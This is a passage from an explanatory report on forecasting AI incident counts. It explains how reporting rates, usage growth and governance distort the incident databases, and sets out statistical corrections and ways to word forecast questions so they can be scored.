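If incidents rose by 30% in a state with a new law and by 80% in similar states without one, the law may well have helped, although a before-and-after comparison would show only the 30% rise. Comparing states works only if they would otherwise have followed the same trend and if people report incidents equally well in all of them.

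AI rarely offers such a comparison. The same few models serve users almost everywhere, so if a developer makes its chatbot safer to comply with EU rules, users in countries without AI rules may get the safer version too. The state laws on frontier models don't create a useful contrast either, because California, New York and Illinois define an incident the same way and regulate largely the same companies. When New York's law takes effect in 2027, those companies will already have been reporting to California for a year.

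Incident counts are even less reliable for comparing governance between countries. Agarwal and Nene found that 424 of the 905 incidents in the AIAAIC repository in May 2024, or 46.9%, came from the United States. India, with about four times as many people, had 21. The United States has more AI companies, more lawsuits over AI and more of the English-language news outlets that the databases rely on, so the gap doesn't show that its AI rules are worse than India's.

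Comparing the present with the years before AI laws doesn't isolate the laws' effect, because the technology has changed as well. Many companies also prepare before a law applies, which spreads any effect over several years and makes the "before" period look safer than it otherwise would.

Weak governance can also reduce the number of reports. Regulators' inquiries, court cases and compulsory filings give journalists material they would not otherwise have. Without California's crash-reporting rule, the public would have learned that Cruise's collisions fell only from the company, if at all. Without intervention, there might therefore be more harm but fewer recorded incidents than with regulation.

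The invented country from the start of this section shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose that actual harms would double from 10,000 to 20,000 over a few years if the government did nothing new:

| What the government does | Actual harms | Reporting probability | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the rules as they are | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Requires reports but does not reduce harm | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
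| Reduces harm but does not require reports | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Does both | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |

The government that does both records twice as many incidents as the one that does nothing, but has half the harm. If the press and the courts in the country that did nothing also lost interest, and the reporting probability there fell to 2%, that country would record only 400 incidents, down from the original 500, even though the harm had doubled.

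## How could a better projection be made?

A better projection would forecast AI use, harm per use and reporting separately and then multiply the results. The existing Poisson forecast extends the yearly total, which treats all three as a single trend. Separating them shows which assumption affects the result most and lets researchers check some of the parts against data that don't come from the news, though it doesn't make the future easier to predict.

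### Growth rates multiply

Suppose each factor grows at a steady rate from 2025, when the AIID recorded 362 incidents. After n years, the yearly total is:

**recorded incidents = 362 × (growth in use × growth in harm per use × growth in reporting)^n**

Each growth figure is a yearly factor, so 1.40 means a 40% rise and 0.90 means a 10% fall. Because small differences compound, a combined factor of 1.26 roughly triples the count in five years, while 1.45 multiplies it by more than six.

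If use grows by 40% a year, actual harm stays level only if harm per use falls by about 29% a year. After five years, harm per use would have to be 81% lower than in 2025.

If reporting is improving, harm per use has to fall faster to keep the recorded count level. If use grows by 40% a year and the probability that an incident is reported grows by 15%, harm per use has to fall by 38% a year, because 1 ÷ (1.40 × 1.15) = 0.62. If it fell by between 29% and 38% a year, actual harm would shrink while the number of incidents recorded each year kept rising.

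### Three scenarios for 2030

The growth rates in this table are assumptions chosen for illustration:

| Scenario | Use | Harm per use | Reporting probability | Recorded incidents in 2030 | Actual harm, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, slow improvement | +40% a year | −10% a year | Steady | About 1,150 | × 3.2 |
| The same, with more reporting | +40% a year | −10% a year | +15% a year | About 2,300 | × 3.2 |
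| Slow growth, faster improvement | +15% a year | −20% a year | Steady | About 240 | × 0.66 |

Growth of 40% is close to the recent growth in ChatGPT's weekly users. The assumed improvements of 10% and 20% a year are smaller than the falls of over 40% that researchers estimated for chatbots and self-driving cars in 2025, because those falls may not last or extend to other harms.

The same number of people come to harm in the first two scenarios, but the database records twice as many incidents in one as in the other. Some growth in reporting is plausible. Atherton, the AIID editor, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. Nobody has measured how fast reporting is growing, but it has to stop growing once every incident is reported. A reporting probability of 2% could rise by 15% a year for decades, while one of 60% would reach 100% in under four years.

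In the last scenario, recorded incidents fall by a third, an outcome the existing forecast's model can't produce. All three scenarios start from the published total of 362. Starting from about 400, the total after late additions, would make each result about a tenth higher.

A serious projection would also give a range for each growth rate. Take the first scenario as the best guess, and suppose there is a 90% chance that each of these holds:

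- use grows by between 15% and 70% a year;
- harm per use changes by between −24% and +6% a year;
- the reporting probability changes by between −12% and +14% a year.

If the three errors are unrelated and each growth rate stays wrong by the same amount for five years, the 90% interval for 2030 runs from about 270 to 4,900 incidents, with roughly a 9% chance that the count is below 362. If the errors instead change independently each year, they partly cancel, and the interval narrows to 600 to 2,200. Persistent errors seem more realistic, because a forecaster who misjudges how fast people are adopting AI will probably be wrong in the same direction for several years.

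Forecasting each type of harm separately would also change the projected total. Suppose half of the 362 incidents belong to a type growing by 40% a year and half to a type growing by 10%. The total grows by 25% in the first year, and extending that rate gives about 1,105 incidents in 2030. Projecting the two types separately gives about 1,265, because the faster-growing type makes up more of the total each year.

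### Why the count can't settle the matter

The scenario with more reporting has a combined growth rate of 45% a year, which is also the rate in the existing forecast. Other combinations produce exactly the same count:

| Use | Harm per use | Reporting probability | Recorded incidents | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +40% | −10% | +15% | +45% | +26% |
| +15% | +26% | Unchanged | +45% | +45% |
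| +40% | −29% | +45% | +45% | Unchanged |

In the top row, AI is becoming safer per use but spreading quickly. In the middle row it is becoming more dangerous, and in the bottom row harm isn't growing. More years of data from the same database wouldn't help anyone choose between the three, because they all predict the same total for any given year.

*A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) addresses a similar problem. If the true number of events follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and victims report each event independently with probability p, the recorded number follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ × p. Recorded counts therefore can't distinguish an average of 1,000 assaults with 5% reported from an average of 250 with 20% reported, since both give an expected count of 50. Assaults reported by US colleges rose by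 nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018. The student population hardly changed, so growth in exposure couldn't explain the rise, but more assaults or more reporting could.

To separate how often crimes happened from how often they were reported, Bradshaw and Blei used national crime statistics, including a survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police. Their results suggest that reporting rates increased. But such estimates depend on the outside information used. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) tested this kind of model in simulations and found that if the assumed reporting rate is far from the truth, the corrected counts will probably be wrong too. For the AIID, assuming that 5% of harms were recorded in 2025 implies 7,240 harms, while assuming 10% implies 3,620.

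### Correcting for late and clustered entries

The easiest bias to correct is reporting lag. A method called nowcasting divides the number of incidents recorded so far by the share that normally arrives by that stage:

**estimated total = recorded so far ÷ share normally recorded by now**

If a database has 350 incidents for a year, and by that point it normally has 70% of the year's eventual total, the estimate is 500. Abraham and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to the AIID's deepfake incidents. Since 2021, 97.7% of those incidents had been reported in the press within four months, so they adjusted only the latest four months, multiplying the count for the most recent month by up to five. With a multiplier that large, one extra incident in that month can add five to the estimate, so chance variation is magnified too.

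Nowcasting needs a good record of past delays, including the time an editor takes to add an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a chart that measures only the delay between an event and the first published report about it. Forecasters could measure the remaining delay, from that report to the incident's addition to the database, by comparing dated copies of the full database, which anyone can download.

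Nowcasting fails when delays change. If an editor starts searching old newspapers from a new country, past delays are a poor guide to how many entries are still to come. Nowcasting also works poorly for very late reports. Abraham and colleagues corrected only the latest six months of self-driving incidents, but the curve they fitted to the delays implies that almost a fifth of such incidents take more than six months to reach the press.

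A projection also has to allow for clustering. In a Poisson model, the variance of a count (a measure of its spread) equals its mean. Incidents often vary more than that, because a famous case can prompt reporters to look for others. Abraham and colleagues give the example of the Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024, which caused a spike in worldwide attention. A negative binomial model allows for this with an extra term:

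**variance = mean + α × mean²**

When α is zero, the negative binomial model is the same as the Poisson model. The AIID recorded an average of 6.5 deepfake incidents a month from March 2022 to September 2025. With that average, the standard deviation is 2.5 in a Poisson model, 5.3 if α is 0.5 and 8.4 if α is 1.5. Abraham and colleagues set α to 1.5, even though 0.5 fitted the data better, because they needed uneven residuals for a later step in their analysis. A forecaster who copied their setting would get prediction intervals that are too wide.

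Clustering matters more for some types of incident than for others. The deepfake counts varied 1.85 times as much as a Poisson model predicts, but for self-driving cars the ratio was 1.2, and the more complicated model was hardly an improvement. (A passage in the paper's appendix puts both ratios between 12 and 14, which conflicts with the paper's results.) Estimating α well takes many months of data. A better estimate makes the width of the interval more accurate, but it doesn't correct a count that is too low or a trend caused by changes in reporting.

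### Estimating what the databases miss

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Biologists developed it to count animals, and researchers now use it to count the victims of wars. *Counting the uncounted* (2026), a study of killings in Guatemala, gives the basic formula, which dates from 1896:

**estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both**

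Suppose one database has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 120 appear in both. The second database then contains 30% of the incidents in the first (120 of 400). If it also contains 30% of all incidents, its 300 entries imply a total of 1,000. The two databases together contain 580 different incidents, so 420 would be missing from both.

The lists have to be independent of each other, and every case has to be equally likely to appear on a list. Both assumptions often fail, according to *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a separate study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports. The AIID and AIM probably violate both. Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw on substantially overlapping sources, and a dramatic case reported in English is more likely than others to appear in either.

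For example, suppose there are 1,000 harms, but only 500 make the news. One database contains 300 of those 500, the other contains 250, and 150 appear in both. The formula gives 300 × 250 ÷ 150 = 500, which is correct for harms in the news but omits the 500 that weren't reported there.

Matching errors push the estimate in the other direction. If researchers fail to notice that 20 pairs of entries describe the same events, the overlap in the earlier example falls from 120 to 100 and the estimated total rises from 1,000 to 1,200. Such errors are likely with AIM because it often splits one event into several entries. AIM also has no bulk download, so Mengesha and colleagues had to export entries in batches of up to 100 and join them.

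A more promising design uses a single database and compares the kinds of source behind each entry. Zens and Sigman (2026) did this in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, using 1,562 deadly incidents recorded between 2014 and 2025. They noted whether international organisations, governments, charities or the media had reported each incident, and treated the four groups as overlapping lists. Their model allows the lists to depend on one another, since journalists may repeat a government's press release. It also allows reporting to change over time and to vary with the number of deaths. They estimate that the database contains between 53% and 72% of all deadly incidents and is more likely to miss those with fewer deaths.

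Researchers could sort the AIID's reports in the same way, into news articles, court filings, academic papers and social media posts. But an editor who already has a newspaper article may not look for the court filing, so a filing's absence from the database doesn't prove that none exists. Zens and Sigman also describe this problem. Harms with no public record would still be hard to estimate.

### Searching with constant effort

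A team could search for incidents every year with the same search terms, languages, newspapers and number of hours, so that changes in its own effort couldn't produce the trend. It could repeat a procedure like the one The AI Incident Database describes, in which the compilers of an early list of incidents ran a series of Google searches and opened the promising links in the top three pages of results. The team would find fewer incidents than an editor who follows every lead, but its yearly totals would be easier to compare.

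AIM comes closer to constant effort than the AIID does, because software screens the articles. But the effort is constant only if the list of news outlets and the models that sort the articles stay the same, and the OECD changed its method in 2024. Constant effort also can't correct for changes in what journalists cover or in how Google ranks results.

Dividing incident counts by the total amount of AI news partly corrects for growth in coverage. The OECD (2026) reported in a January conference talk that incidents were stable as a share of all AI events it detected, although AIM's website now describes a fall. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares 14 themes by their share of coverage and sorts them into increasing, intermittent and declining. A theme with a declining share may still have as many incidents as before.

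A team can also check what its own screening misses. The study of police crash reports had only one source, so its researchers couldn't use capture-recapture and instead audited reports their system had not flagged. This helped them adjust the number of crashes from 5,333 to 5,467. The same check would work for AIM. If its models reject 10,000 news events and people find five real incidents in a random sample of 500 of them, AIM has probably missed about 100. With only five cases in the sample, the true figure could easily be half or double that.

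### Counting harms too severe to miss

Another option is to follow only harms so serious that they nearly always become public, such as deaths caused by robotaxis. If nearly all of these harms are already reported, better reporting can't raise the count much, so an increase should reflect more harm. Zens and Sigman's finding that deadlier incidents are more likely to be reported supports this approach.

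Its main weakness is that the numbers are small. A rise from 10 deaths to 14 is a 40% increase, but chance alone often produces a difference that large. Severe harms may also follow a different trend from mild ones, and some are hard to attribute to AI. For example, a family may never learn that a relative who died by suicide had been confiding in a chatbot.

The approach also needs reliable severity labels, which the AIID doesn't yet have. Abraham and colleagues used an existing label to grade 75 self-driving incidents and found 33 negligible, 39 minor and three substantial. None was graded severe, although the incidents included fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018. The label appears to measure the impact on regulation or society, not physical injury, so anyone counting severe harms would have to grade the incidents again.

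### Measuring harm and use directly

Surveys can reach victims who never told a journalist or the police. Researchers could ask a random sample of adults whether they had lost money to a scam in the past year, whether the scammer used a cloned voice, and whether they reported it. The researchers could then estimate the amount of harm and the share of it that people report.

Such a survey has to be large. If 1% of 10,000 respondents say they were victims, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. A rise to 1.25% the following year would be a 25% increase in harm but wouldn't be statistically significant. Even the US crime survey that Bradshaw and Blei used has this problem. Its estimate for sexual assault among people aged 18 to 20 rose from 1.2 per 1,000 in 2014 to 10.1 in 2018, and the government marks the 2014 figure as unreliable. Surveys also can't count harms that victims don't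 recognise, such as an unfair rejection by hiring software.

The companies that run AI systems would be the best source of data on exposure. A useful disclosure would give the number of conversations or agent tasks each year by country and purpose, with consistent definitions and an outside check. Few companies publish anything close to this. For example, according to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 Google had not published a figure for Gemini equivalent to OpenAI's figure on suicidal users. Company data would still leave out open-weight models running on private computers.

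A projection should leave out any type of harm for which the data are poor. Mengesha and colleagues prefer direct measurement, then a combination of partial sources, then expert estimates. They give no estimate if experts can't agree or if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

Combining usage data with a survey of actual harm would show how much of the growth in recorded incidents comes from use, harm per use and reporting. Suppose recorded incidents grow by 45% and company data show that use grew by 40%. Harm per use and reporting must together account for the remaining growth of about 4% (1.45 ÷ 1.40). If a survey then shows that actual harm rose by 26%, harm per use must have fallen by 10% (1.26 ÷ 1.40) and the probability of reporting must have risen by about 15% (1.45 ÷ 1.26). Real estimates would have wide margins of error, but they could still rule out some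 of the combinations that fit the incident count.

### Writing a forecast question that can be scored

A projection is more useful if someone can later check it, which requires the question to specify exactly what will be counted. Roche's question on Good Judgment Open about healthcare incidents and hazards did much of this well. It named the database, the industry filter and the months, gave the totals for the two previous years, and offered five ranges as answers. It said the outcome would be taken from the OECD's chart once data for May were available. But it didn't set a date for reading the chart or say what would happen if the OECD later added or relabelled entries.

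That gap can change which forecast counts as correct. On the opening day, the crowd gave 72.5% to a total between 105 and 134 and 18.5% to one between 135 and 164. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, and here ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). If the chart showed 134, the crowd would score about 0.12, which is very good. If the OECD added one more entry before anyone checked, the total would be 135 and the score about 1.2.

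A better question about the AIID might be: "How many incidents dated 2027 will the AIID's full download contain on 31 December 2028?" The extra year gives editors time to add late cases, and the fixed date means that later additions don't count. Forecasters who want an earlier result could ask the same question for 31 March 2028 as well. The difference between the two totals would also help them to estimate reporting lag. Some further details would need to go in the fine print:

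- **What counts as one incident.** The simplest rule is to count the database's own entries, so that nobody has to argue afterwards about how to count a repeated failure.
- **Which definition applies.** The question should say whether near harms or hazards count, and what happens if the editors change their rules before the deadline.
- **Who assigns the category.** This matters for a question about one type of harm, because nobody has applied any of the AIID's classification schemes to the whole database, as Sidhu and colleagues point out.
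- **Where the data will come from if the database closes.** The person running the question should save a copy on the chosen date.

Counting victims instead of entries would be unreliable because a few entries can account for most of the total. When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to count harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm in the AIID, they got two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries about general patterns of harm.

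A published yearly series can also serve as a fixed source, as long as the question specifies the edition. For example, Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) reproduces the AI Index's figures, which stay the same until the next edition.

Resolving questions about severe events depends less on late entries and more on judgement. The Metaculus question about an AI malfunction measures damage in 2021 dollars, so inflation doesn't make its threshold easier to reach. Someone still has to decide whether a malfunction caused the event, so a question like this should name the investigator or court whose finding will count.

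Asking forecasters about the factors themselves would also help. Alongside the number of robotaxi incidents in 2027, they could predict the miles driven and the injury crashes per million miles. Someone who expected 30% more miles and a steady crash rate might get the total right even though miles had doubled and the rate had fallen by 35%. Separate predictions would reveal both mistakes.

To forecast the effect of governance, a forecasting site could ask for two forecasts of the 2028 total, one if the United States passes a federal AI safety law by the end of 2026 and one if it doesn't. Only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored. The difference between the two also wouldn't isolate the law's effect, because legislators are more likely to act after a year of serious incidents. Forecasters might therefore expect more incidents with the law than without it, even if they believe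 the law would reduce harm.
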